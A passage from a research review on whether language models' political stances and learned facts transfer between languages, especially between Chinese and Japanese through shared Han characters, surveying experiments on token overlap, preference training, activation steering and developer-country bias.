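| The half furthest apart in meaning | 55.9% | 3.7% |
| None | 36.4% | 0.4% |

In English, all four models got about 77 to 78% of the sentence pairs right. The model without shared tokens had learned the task as well as the others, but could hardly do it in Chinese.

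Tokens with the same meaning in both languages helped most, although they made up only 10 to 20% of the text. For English and Chinese, these tokens are often English words that Chinese writers use. Chinese and Japanese have far more words in common, including ordinary ones such as 政府 (government), so the effect could well be larger for them.

The models also represented shared tokens similarly even when their meanings differed. When English and Chinese shared only the tokens furthest apart in meaning, the models' internal values for those tokens became more alike across the two languages than those for words with the same meaning. This matters for a word like 台湾, which refers to the same island in Beijing and Tokyo but appears in very different political statements in each.

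The same technique shows whether a rule of grammar can transfer between languages. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with "dogs", although "donkey" is closer. A learner who has only seen sentences like "Dogs play" cannot tell whether the verb agrees with the subject or with the nearest noun. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* first trained small models on English, German, Russian or Japanese, with or without sentences that show which rule is correct. It then trained all the models on English text without such sentences. If a model still preferred "play" to "plays", it must have learned the rule in the first stage.

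The table shows how many percentage points the informative sentences added to accuracy on English test sentences. Without the informative sentences, the models scored between 51% and 56% when the languages shared all their common tokens, compared with 50% for guessing.

| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
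| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the rule hardly transferred even from English to English once the second stage used new numbers for the same words. Sharing 1,000 tokens was enough to restore the transfer. The failure of Japanese is less informative because Japanese has very few sentences that reveal the rule.

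The design may overstate the importance of shared tokens. During the second stage, the researchers froze the model's layers, so the model could adapt to the new text only through its embeddings. In ordinary training the layers also keep changing, and they might connect the languages in other ways.

### Facts that stay in one language

The strongest evidence for the view concerns facts and comes from models trained in the ordinary way. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They inserted paraphrases of each fact into the training text of bilingual models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, with the full set of facts covering every combination of the two counts. They then used multiple-choice questions to test whether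 the models knew each fact.

Because the facts are invented, the researchers know exactly how often the model read each one. They fitted the equation

accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B + ε,

where N_A and N_B are the number of times the fact appeared in languages A and B, α is the accuracy without any exposure and ε is the error. The ratio 100 × β_B / β_A is then the value of reading a fact in B, as a percentage of the value of reading it in A. At 100%, it makes no difference which language the model read. At 0%, reading the fact in B is useless for answering in A. Gaber and colleagues average the two directions.

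The score for English and Arabic was 0.9%. The model learned facts in both languages, but almost none transferred between them. To find out why, the researchers replaced Arabic with a second copy of English that had its own token numbers. The two "languages" now had the same words, grammar and spelling, but the score was still about zero.

| Languages | What they share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | An ordinary joint vocabulary | 0.9% |
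| Two copies of English | No tokens | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English | 20% of each embedding | 8.6% |
| Two copies of English | 50% of each embedding | 82.7% |
| Two copies of English | The same embeddings at the start only | 78.6% |
| English and Arabic | Tokens matched by word-for-word translation | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic | Tokens matched by a shuffled dictionary | 3.0% |
| English and Arabic | Latin letters, with Arabic spelled by sound | −0.3% |

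The small negative scores are noise around zero. Most of these models had 360 million parameters, but their small size does not explain the low scores. A model with 7 billion parameters scored −1.5% on the two copies of English and 5.9% on English and Arabic.

The last three rows are the most relevant to Han characters. In the first, a program replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. The result reads like "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". This raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same replacement raised the Russian score from 1.9% to 23.3%. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English one, so sharing tokens without sharing meanings helped little. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters did not raise the score.

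Written Japanese partly resembles the rewritten Arabic, because it has its own grammar and word order but writes many of its nouns and verb stems with the same characters as Chinese words of the same meaning. By this reasoning, Han characters should carry facts between Chinese and Japanese much better than the Latin alphabet does between two unrelated languages.

The resemblance is only partial. The dictionary covered 99.7% of the words in the Arabic text, while Japanese shares no tokens with Chinese for kana or for many words that the two reforms changed differently. Gaber and colleagues also tried sharing only some of the tokens between English and Arabic, and found this ineffective. The benefit of partial sharing between the two copies of English depended on how common the shared tokens were. These results are hard to reconcile with the grammar experiment, where 1,000 shared tokens were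 enough. A single rule about verbs may need fewer shared tokens than thousands of separate facts.

Transfer also depended on direction. A fact read in rewritten Arabic was worth 17.9% of one read in English, but the reverse figure was only 7.3%. The researchers' explanation is that the rewritten Arabic consists entirely of English tokens, while many English words never occur in it. Transfer from Chinese to Japanese could likewise differ from transfer the other way.

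### Letters, word pieces and sounds

Sharing a script usually means sharing several things at once: the characters, the longer tokens made from them and, in an alphabet, a rough guide to pronunciation. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, separated these by training 16 models from scratch on four groups of eight languages, with the text in one of four forms:

- the usual script of each language
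- a phonetic alphabet
- Latin letters (romanization)
- Latin letters in a simple cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet by a different amount for each language

The cipher leaves the languages with the same letters but removes any resemblance between their words. Shifting English by four letters turns "apple" into "ettpi", while a related word in another language becomes a string that doesn't resemble it.

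Romanization worked best in seven of eight comparisons, but the cipher also did surprisingly well. Models trained on eight dissimilar languages in different scripts labelled parts of speech in new languages with 82% accuracy using the usual scripts, 90% using the cipher and 91% using romanization. Most of the gain therefore came from having familiar letters at all, since a tokenizer turns a script it has never seen into "unknown" tokens. This benefit doesn't apply to Chinese and Japanese in a modern model, whose tokenizer can represent both.

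The remaining difference between romanization and the cipher is more relevant. Jung and colleagues found that sharing longer tokens was associated with better results, and sharing single characters with worse ones. They suggest that short tokens vary too much in meaning to be a reliable link. This problem probably doesn't apply to Han characters, because 国 means "country" in both Chinese and Japanese, while the letter "t" has no meaning of its own. In this respect, a Han character is closer to a multi-letter piece of an English word than to a single letter.

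An experiment with artificial languages gives a better idea of how token size affects transfer. In *An In-Vitro Study on Cross-Lingual Generalization in Language Models*, Cosma (2026) generated pairs of languages with the same grammar and concepts but different words. For example, the stem "caqujna" could become "nawcaqjna" in one language and "agcaqujna" in the other. Over 700 runs, he varied how similar the words were, how much of the text was in the smaller language, and how the tokenizer worked. He also removed a quarter of the words for properties from the smaller language's training text. He then tested whether the model could still produce those words where they fit, having seen the concepts only in the larger language.

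Word similarity mattered less for transfer than the amount of text in the smaller language and the vocabulary size. A large vocabulary often made transfer worse because it stored whole words as single tokens, which hid the parts they had in common. Cosma measured how many tokens each missing word shared with the most similar word the model had seen. The average correlated at 0.62 with the best transfer the model reached.

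The same is true of the PRC's name, where a single token for the whole Chinese form removes the overlap with Japanese. A model with more long Chinese tokens may therefore transfer less from Chinese to Japanese. Real Chinese and Japanese also share many forms that have different meanings in the two languages, a complication absent from the artificial languages.

Two further studies changed the script of natural languages. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on eight languages, in their usual scripts, in romanized form and in a phonetic alphabet. Romanization gave the best results at every size, and its lead over the usual scripts grew with model size. For the smallest models, average scores on the sentence-pair task were 69.4 with the usual scripts, 70.5 with the phonetic alphabet and 72.6 with romanization.

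The gains did not follow the number of tokens that languages shared. English and Spanish shared fewer tokens in the phonetic alphabet, but transfer between them held up. Romanization leaves English text unchanged, yet the English score rose from 75.9 to 79.0. English may have gained from what the model learned in other languages, or from a vocabulary that no longer had to cover so many scripts. Romanization also shortened the training text from 50 billion tokens to 33 billion.

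The timing of the change mattered. When Zhang and colleagues switched the smallest model trained on the usual scripts to romanized text only for the final training on the task, its average score fell from 69.4 to 63.5. The model had formed links between tokens and meanings during pretraining, and it could not use them with the new spellings.

The other study, *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), romanized text in seven languages, including Japanese and Korean. Models trained on the romanized text showed more influence of a first language on a second, both helpful and harmful. The helpful influence grew more, and the increase in harmful influence was not statistically significant, though a test with only seven languages could easily have missed a modest effect.

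### What is special about Han characters

None of these experiments changes how many tokens Chinese and Japanese share and then measures transfer between them. The closest evidence shows what happens to each language when its characters are removed.

Zheng and Zhou rewrote Chinese Wikipedia in pinyin, the standard romanization, with tone marks, and trained small models on the original and on the rewritten text. Pinyin spells many words the same way. *Quánlì*, for instance, can be 权利 (rights), 权力 (power) or 全力 (with full effort), and in one case 41 Chinese tokens became a single pinyin form.

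The pinyin models were worse at predicting text. Their perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about what comes next, was 10.5 per character, compared with 9.1 for models trained on the original characters. This was partly because pinyin takes more tokens, so the pinyin models saw less of the text for the same amount of computing. When Zheng and Zhou allowed for this, pinyin perplexity fell only to 10.4. On pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the pinyin models chose correctly 61% of the time and the character models 68%.

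In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) found a similar loss in Japanese. They trained separate models on Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Vietnamese, in the usual script and in romanized form, and compared them on five tasks. Romanization made almost no difference in four of the languages. With the more precise of two romanization programs, scores fell by 2.1 points in Chinese and 1.3 in Japanese, and with the cruder one, both fell by about two points more. The losses were largest in tasks that label individual words or characters. In tasks on whole sentences, the models could usually work out the meaning from context.

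Both studies support one step in the argument, that Han characters carry distinctions of meaning that phonetic spelling loses, so two languages that share them share more than a set of letters. Sharing Han characters is closer to Gaber and colleagues' word-for-word translation, which helped, than to their spelling of Arabic in Latin letters, which didn't.

Ebing and colleagues also trained models on all six languages together to see whether extra overlap would cause interference, and found no sign of it. Chinese scored 1.9 points lower in the joint model than in a Chinese-only model with the usual scripts, and 1.8 points lower with romanized text. These scores measure accuracy and leave open whether political associations cross between languages. A model can label names and topics in Japanese as well as before and still have picked up a mainland Chinese view of Taiwan.

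### Evidence that overlap is not enough

Some recent results count against treating shared tokens as the main explanation. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, either on one language (English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese) or on English and one of the others. Their tokenizers all had 64,000 tokens but covered two, five, 20 or 419 languages, and the one covering 419 had few tokens for each.

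The researchers measured two things that people often take to go together. Alignment is the proportion of sentences whose internal values in one language are closest to those of their own translation in the other. Transfer is the improvement in predicting a language when the model has also trained on a second one:

transfer = (error when trained on one language − error when trained on both) / error when trained on one language,

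with the same amount of text in the language being tested.

Tokenizers that gave each language more tokens considerably raised alignment in the first half of the model's layers but barely changed transfer. Averaged over the language pairs, transfer with each of the four tokenizers was within half a percentage point of the overall mean. With all four tokenizers, adding English text helped French, made little difference to German, and slightly harmed Arabic and Chinese.

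This experiment varied the share of the vocabulary that each language received, not the number of tokens the languages had in common, so it does not contradict the studies that removed shared tokens. The two pairs with a common script transferred better than the other two, but English, German and French are also related languages, so the design cannot separate the effect of kinship from that of script. The more useful lesson is that similar internal values for a Chinese sentence and its Japanese translation would not prove that training a model in one language had changed its answers in the other.

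Token overlap plays an even smaller role in comparisons across many languages. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026), it explained about 4% of the variation in transfer among 24 languages, while a statistical model based on the languages' structural features explained 49%. Script was still the single factor most strongly related to transfer. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that some of the internal mechanisms models use for grammar work across languages that do not share a script.

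Shared tokens are therefore not necessary for every kind of transfer. The evidence that transfer depends on them is strongest for specific facts, where Gaber and colleagues found almost no transfer without them, and weaker for grammar and general skill.

### From shared words to whole statements

A political stance concerns a whole statement, and the words that Chinese and Japanese share mostly name its topic. The Japanese sentence 台湾は中国の一部です affirms that Taiwan is part of China, and 台湾は中国の一部ではありません denies it. Both contain the shared names 台湾 and 中国, and they differ only in the kana at the end. Training on Chinese can change the embeddings of the two names, but both sentences use those embeddings, so the change cannot by itself make a model accept one sentence and reject the other.

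Embeddings can carry associations, for example between Taiwan and the idea of a province, but even these may not transfer between Chinese and Japanese. The Chinese word for province is 省, which in modern Japanese usually means a government ministry, as in 外務省 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs). For a stance to transfer, the later layers must also turn the association into the same answer in both languages.

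The invented facts are the best reason to think that this can happen. "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles" has the same form as "Taiwan is a province of the PRC", since both are statements of what a named thing is. When the two copies of English shared half of each embedding, most of the value of such a fact carried over from one copy to the other. The link between the name and the description carried over, not just a vague association of words.

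But the model had no text that contradicted the invented facts about what Cultramive sells, while Japanese text contains plenty of its own statements about Taiwan. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a statement in Chinese has 12.6% as much influence as one in Japanese, the figure for English and rewritten Arabic. A claim that appears 1,000 times in Chinese would then count for as much as 126 appearances in Japanese, and a few hundred Japanese statements to the contrary could outweigh it. The real effect would not scale this simply, because each repetition of a fact adds less than the one before. Still, the example suggests that Chinese text would have most influence on topics that Japanese writers rarely discuss.

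Words that express a position vary in how closely their written forms match between Chinese and Japanese. "Support" is 支持 in Japanese and in both Chinese standards. "Oppose" is 反対 in Japanese, 反对 in Simplified and 反對 in Traditional, so the three share only the first character. Names also vary. Japanese newspapers write Xi Jinping's name as 習近平, which matches the Traditional form, while mainland text uses 习近平. If shared tokens carry a stance, mainland claims about Taiwan should transfer to Japanese more easily than mainland claims about Xi.

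## The view that a stance is learned once and shows in every language

On the opposite view, the spelling of a name makes no difference. A model's early layers convert words into an internal form that is much the same in every language, the middle layers work out an answer in that form, and the last layers put the answer into the language of the conversation. Training that changes the model's answer about Taiwan would then change it in every language. Mainland claims about Xi Jinping would carry over to Japanese as easily as mainland claims about Taiwan, and answers in Korean and English would shift about as much as answers in Japanese.

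Storing an opinion once takes less capacity than storing it separately for every language, which is some reason to expect a model to share stances across languages. The bilingual models that failed to carry invented facts from one language to the other show that such sharing is not automatic. But those experiments concerned pretraining, and most of the evidence for a shared stance comes from post-training, when the model already knows many languages.

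### English training, answers in five languages

The best evidence comes from Weeber and colleagues. They started with 15 models that could already follow instructions, and 239 statements from European voting advice applications. These applications are websites that ask users whether they agree with policy statements and show which parties are closest to their views. Each statement was available in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

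Rewording a question often changes a model's answer, so the researchers first checked which models had stable opinions. They used each statement in its original form, in three paraphrases, as a negation and as an opposite. They put each version into six question templates, with the answer options in both orders, and sampled 30 answers for each combination. This produced 516,240 answers per model and language. Only six models passed at least half of the robustness tests, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

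These six models gave much the same political answers in all five languages. The overall left-right position of their answers did not differ significantly between English and any other language, though the answers favored environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian. In opinion surveys, average political views vary considerably between European countries, but the models did not reproduce that variation.

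A model that gives similar answers in five languages may have a single stance, or it may have five separate sets of opinions that agree because the training texts in all five languages lean the same way. To find out which, the researchers changed the model's opinions in one language and checked whether its opinions in the other four changed too.

The researchers took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language election manifestos from seven countries. They used each statement in two questions, one for each order of the answer options, which gave 20,000 examples. To make a model more left-wing, they marked "agree" as the better answer to left-wing statements and "disagree" as the better answer to right-wing ones. To make a model more right-wing, they did the reverse. Half of the examples called for disagreement, so a model could not succeed by agreeing with everything.

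The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which works as follows:

1. The program gives the model a question with two possible answers, one preferred and one rejected.
2. It calculates the probability of each answer, both in the model being trained and in a frozen copy of the original.
3. It measures how much the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one since training began.
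4. It adjusts the model to make that gain larger.

In symbols, training reduces

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r)) ] ),

where w is the preferred answer, r the rejected one, p a probability in the model being trained and p₀ the same probability in the frozen copy. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. Suppose the original model gives "agree" and "disagree" a probability of 0.5 each, and the preferred answer is "agree". At the start, the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises "agree" to 0.8 and lowers "disagree" to 0.2, the expression rises to 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

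The DPO formula contains only an English question and two English answers, so any change in the model's German answers is a side effect. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training in several languages, suggests why this side effect might be common. DPO depends on the gap between two answers' scores, not on the scores themselves. So the training can carry over to German even if the model is less well calibrated there than in English, as long as it ranks the answers consistently within each language.

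Weeber and colleagues trained left-wing and right-wing versions of two models, Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5, which has about 3 billion parameters. On most issues, the models' opinions moved in the intended direction in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger because both models had started on the left. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages. Llama 3.1 showed a few small differences after right-wing training, but only those on the welfare state were significant.

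The researchers also asked the models to write short opinion pieces, for example on public or private healthcare. The left-trained versions were the most left-wing and the right-trained versions were the least, although nearly all of them stayed on the left. The training therefore changed more than whether the models chose "agree" or "disagree".

The training did, however, lower the share of usable answers unevenly, from 99% to 96% in English but from 98% to 87% in both French and Spanish. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures cover all six stable models and the later ones only the trained versions. Weeber and colleagues think the models may have started to answer non-English questions in English.

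### What the five languages have in common

The five languages share an alphabet, many words and an Indo-European ancestor, so kinship could explain the uniform shift just as well as spelling or meaning could. A tokenizer may well split words such as *Privatisierung* (German), *privatización* (Spanish) and *privatizzazione* (Italian) into some of the same pieces. Weeber and colleagues say that their experiments cannot identify the mechanism, and that the results might differ for languages such as Chinese or Arabic.

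Some details point toward shared meaning. A German answer such as *stimme zu* has no word in common with "agree", so training could not have made it more likely only by raising the probability of a shared output token. Weeber and colleagues also used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added components, usually placed inside the layers and not in the embedding table. If they followed that practice, the embeddings of words common to English and German never changed, and the shift must have happened in the layers, where the model combines words into statements. A change there would also explain how a model can come to accept one sentence and reject its negation, a result that changes to the embeddings of shared names cannot produce by themselves.

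Shared tokens may still have mattered during pretraining. Skills hardly passed from English to Chinese in models pretrained without common tokens, whereas Llama 3.1 had been pretrained on text in many languages with overlapping vocabularies before Weeber and colleagues trained it further. Shared spelling may first help link meanings across two languages, and a stance may later pass between the languages through those links.

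A further limitation is that the training language was English, and training in Chinese may not affect Japanese in the same way. English dominates the training data of most models, and Weeber and colleagues cite earlier work in which the models' internal concepts were closer to English than to other languages. They suggest that English may act as a "first language", so that changes made in English affect all the others.

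### Training effects that cross scripts

Experiments on other kinds of behaviour show that the effects of preference training can carry over to languages written in other scripts. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless English texts, then had them continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, including Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Russian. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, the smallest model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3.

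Li and colleagues also looked for the cause in the model's neurons, units that respond to a certain pattern in the text and make certain words more likely. Some neurons both responded to toxic prompts and promoted toxic words in several languages. After DPO on English, these neurons responded much less, so the model became less toxic in all those languages. If a political stance depended on similar neurons, training in one language would change it in the others too.

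Neither script nor language family explains which languages benefited least. In mGPT these were Hindi, Korean and Czech, though Czech, like English, is an Indo-European language written in the Latin alphabet. The researchers attribute this to mGPT having seen less text in these languages, which made its internal representations of them less similar to those of English. A model's ability to match sentences with their translations was a good predictor of how well the training would transfer.

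But toxicity is easier to recognise across languages than a position on a territorial dispute. Li and colleagues note that even safety training, in earlier studies that taught models to refuse harmful requests, showed only limited transfer to other languages, including Chinese.

Skills can also transfer between unrelated languages that use different scripts. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) tested a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, in eleven languages. For two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese more than training in any of the other foreign languages tested. Training in Swahili transferred much less well, though it still helped.

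An older experiment on values gave this view less support. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) further trained Google's mT5 on passages from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, which all use different scripts. Before and after this training, the model completed 237 statements from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, in 13 languages. For example, it chose whether doing interesting work is "important" or "unimportant".

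Training on only 2,000 sentences from the Bible or the Quran changed between 9% and 43% of the answers, depending on the languages and the text. On average, just 14% of the changes were specific to one training language. The training language therefore seemed to matter little, but the content of the text did not seem to matter much either. Choenni and colleagues traced each change to the training sentences that had influenced it most. When training in two languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of these sentences were translations of each other.

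The answers that changed also varied by test language, so Choenni and colleagues suspected that the model stored values separately for each language. Further training of any kind probably upset the model's least certain answers. That is not stance transfer as meant here, in which training on a claim in one language makes the model more likely to accept it in another. Their main model had only 300 million parameters, so the result may not apply to current models.

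### No special gain for related languages

If training transferred better between related languages, training a model in Arabic should improve its Hebrew more than its Japanese. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, using seven models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained the models on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in six Arabic dialects, then tested them in three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and in Japanese, Korean and French. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the model that improved most, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

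| Language | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 41 | 85 | +44 |
| Maltese | 32 | 73 | +41 |
| Amharic | 30 | 52 | +22 |
| French | 58 | 91 | +33 |
| Korean | 56 | 88 | +32 |
| Japanese | 55 | 84 | +29 |

The Semitic languages had no consistent advantage. Across all seven models, they gained about 8 percentage points less than the other languages after adjusting for their lower starting scores. Models that had done well before the training hardly improved in any language.

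The GPT-OSS models also improved by a similar amount without any training when they could reason before answering. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the Arabic training mainly taught the models how to handle the format of the test. This was easy to transfer because the instructions were in Arabic and the answer was a digit from 1 to 4 in every test language.

The study is good evidence against a general benefit from kinship, but weak evidence against a benefit from shared characters. Haj Ahmed and colleagues found that similarity of script did not predict the gains, but they compared scripts by type. They counted Hebrew as close to Arabic because both write mainly consonants, although the two use different letters. None of the test languages shares letters with Arabic the way Japanese shares characters with Chinese.

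### Steering political views from English

Researchers can also change a model's political answers without training it, using activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values while it writes. If a set of numbers calculated from English text also changes answers in other languages, the model must share some political representation between English and those languages.

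Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tried this on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and recorded the output of every attention head, a component that brings in information from other positions in the text. They then selected the 256 heads, a quarter of the total, whose outputs best distinguished the two groups. For each selected head they calculated the direction

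v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖,

where μ₁ is the average output for one political side and μ₀ the average for the other. While the model was answering, they added α·s·v to the head's output. Here s is the typical spread of the outputs along v, and α is the strength of the intervention.

The effect was measured with the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements that places a person on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. The English directions shifted the model's position in English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish. Turkish, unlike the other four, is not an Indo-European language, so the effect does not require the languages to be related. But all five use the Latin alphabet, so a shared script could still explain the effect.

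Steering also damaged the model's answers in some languages. At one strength, pushing the model toward liberal views raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 in Turkish, but only from 0 to 1.4 in English. A direction derived from English does not fit every language equally well.

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that languages do not share a ready-made political direction. It reports that a model's political answers differed systematically across 33 languages. Its method rotates the model's internal values for each language to match those for English before applying the steering. A rotation changes the orientation of a set of points but not the distances between them. If it is enough to make steering work, the model may organise political ideas in a similar way in each language without storing them in exactly the same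 place.

### Different answers, similar shifts

Some of these studies found large differences between languages, which seems to contradict a single stance. In all seven models that Gurgurov and colleagues tested, political positions differed significantly across 14 languages. The number of significant differences generally grew with model size. On the social axis, 16 of the 91 language pairs differed in the version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, compared with 43 in the version with 32 billion. Larger models do not necessarily have more separate opinions, because more consistent answers make small differences easier to detect. In the larger of two Aya models, for example, 53 pairs differed significantly even though nearly all the languages sat in a tight cluster.

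A model's political stances can differ between languages even when the languages share an alphabet and an ancestor. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass test to five models in English, Spanish and French. They compared the models in pairs, for example to see which was further left. Four or five of the ten pairs changed order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. New translations of the test produced the same broad pattern, but the wording affected the size of particular differences and sometimes their direction.

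Other results suggest that a model's political stances are broadly similar across languages. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models answered the test in 14 languages while playing people with different ideologies. Changing the language often moved a position by 0.5 to 0.8 points but usually left the ideologies in the same order. In every language, a model playing a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner of the compass than to the authoritarian right.

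A stance can also transfer completely when a model starts from different positions in two languages. Suppose a model scores −2 in English and −1 in French, and English training moves both scores by +3. The new scores, +1 and +2, still differ, but the training had the same effect on both. Discussing the work of Weeber and colleagues, Levy Yeyati and colleagues similarly point out that uniform shifts after one round of training do not mean that all the differences left by a company's full training process must be uniform too.

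The script gap is harder to reconcile with a single stance. NVIDIA's Bolt gave opposite answers to the same Chinese sentence about Taiwan when it was written in two sets of characters. A model that stored its position purely by meaning could not do this, so Bolt must at least adjust its stored position according to the script of the question.

### Where a model learns its stance

When a stance forms matters because most of the evidence for the view that shared tokens matter comes from pretraining, while most of the evidence for a shared stance comes from later training. If companies mainly create political stances in post-training, the uniform shifts that Weeber and colleagues found are the better guide to what will happen.

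Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models, which had only gone through pretraining, with the post-trained chat models that the same companies made from them. They wrote 79 short scenarios about a conflict between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries, with each country in each role, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and which less. For the main results, they kept the 31 scenarios in which models usually named different countries in answer to the two questions, as they would if they had a real preference.

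The score for China is the logarithm of the odds that the model favours it over the other country. Zero is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. For questions in English, Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 before post-training to +2.91 afterwards, which means odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training had much less effect on the other three Chinese models. Baichuan 2 moved from −0.25 to +0.17 and GLM 4 from −1.47 to −0.10, while Yi 1.5 moved slightly against China, from −0.47 to −0.72. The three Western models moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04.

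Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction associated with their developer's country. With so few models, this could be chance. A test that counts only the direction of each shift gives a p-value of 0.125, and one that also uses its size gives 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

Qwen's pro-China preference appeared in every language tested, at +2.91 in English, +1.92 in Chinese and +0.89 in French. Shared characters cannot explain the preference in English and French, so this result supports the idea of a common stance. Alternatively, Alibaba's post-training may have included pro-China material in several languages, in which case the stance did not need to transfer between them. Bladon and Bent note that companies disclose too little about post-training to identify even which stage caused the shift.

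Prompts in Chinese instead of English had a mixed effect on the score for China. The table shows how much the score rose or fell.

| Model | Developer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI, France | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI, China | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| Llama 3 | Meta, United States | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 | Google, United States | +0.13 | +0.61 |
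| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI, China | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan, China | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba, China | +0.13 | −0.99 |

Five of the seven post-trained models favoured China more in Chinese, but this result is not statistically significant. Post-training did not significantly increase the effect of the language either. The largest figure, for Mistral, is the least reliable, because in English the model assigned only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers. The base models shifted less, but all seven shifted toward China. This suggests that pretraining on Chinese text leaves at least a slight political association with the language.

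The study's title is stronger than its evidence. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell whether post-training creates a preference or only reveals an existing one in a multiple-choice test. Qwen's score also depended on the test format. When the researchers let the model explain its reasoning first, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it chose China about as often as the other country. The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the topics on which Chinese companies probably have the strongest preferences.

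Another method points to pretraining. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured how well models predict different parties' texts in 37 languages. Both base and post-trained models found the texts of social-democratic parties easier to predict than those of nationalist parties. The perplexity of the parties' European Parliament speeches in each base model correlated almost perfectly with their perplexity in its post-trained version (r = 0.99).

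The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Perplexity measures how familiar a party's language is to the model, not whether the model agrees with it. A model may learn in pretraining what mainland Chinese statements about Taiwan sound like, and learn in post-training whether to affirm them. Japanese models built on Chinese ones could then inherit either or both, depending on whether developers start from a base model or a chat model.

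### Chinese models and American values

Broader moral values seem to depend even less on the language of the question. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first has 36 statements about moral principles such as care, loyalty and authority. The second has 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or corporal punishment can be justified. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,000 Chinese and American people for the first questionnaire and more than 5,000 for the second.

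All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, models from China leaned less toward American answers than models from the United States did, but this difference was only about a tenth of the overall lean. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, also made little difference. The lean on the World Values Survey came mainly from a few questions. For example, models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

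Haslett and colleagues suggest several possible causes. About half of the text on the web is in English, so Chinese companies train on much of the same material as American ones. Some may also have trained on the output of American models. Companies in both countries also use post-training to make their models helpful and harmless, and American respondents gave more weight to avoiding harm than Chinese respondents did.

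These results fit the idea that a model learns general values once, largely from English, and applies them in Chinese as well. They are much weaker evidence about stances on claims such as "Taiwan is part of the PRC". Chinese rules require models to reflect socialist values, and a company can train specific answers on a few sensitive topics without changing how its model answers questions about divorce. Haslett and colleagues also could not use the World Values Survey's questions about political regimes, because the survey has no Chinese answers to them.

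## The view that script tells the model where a text comes from

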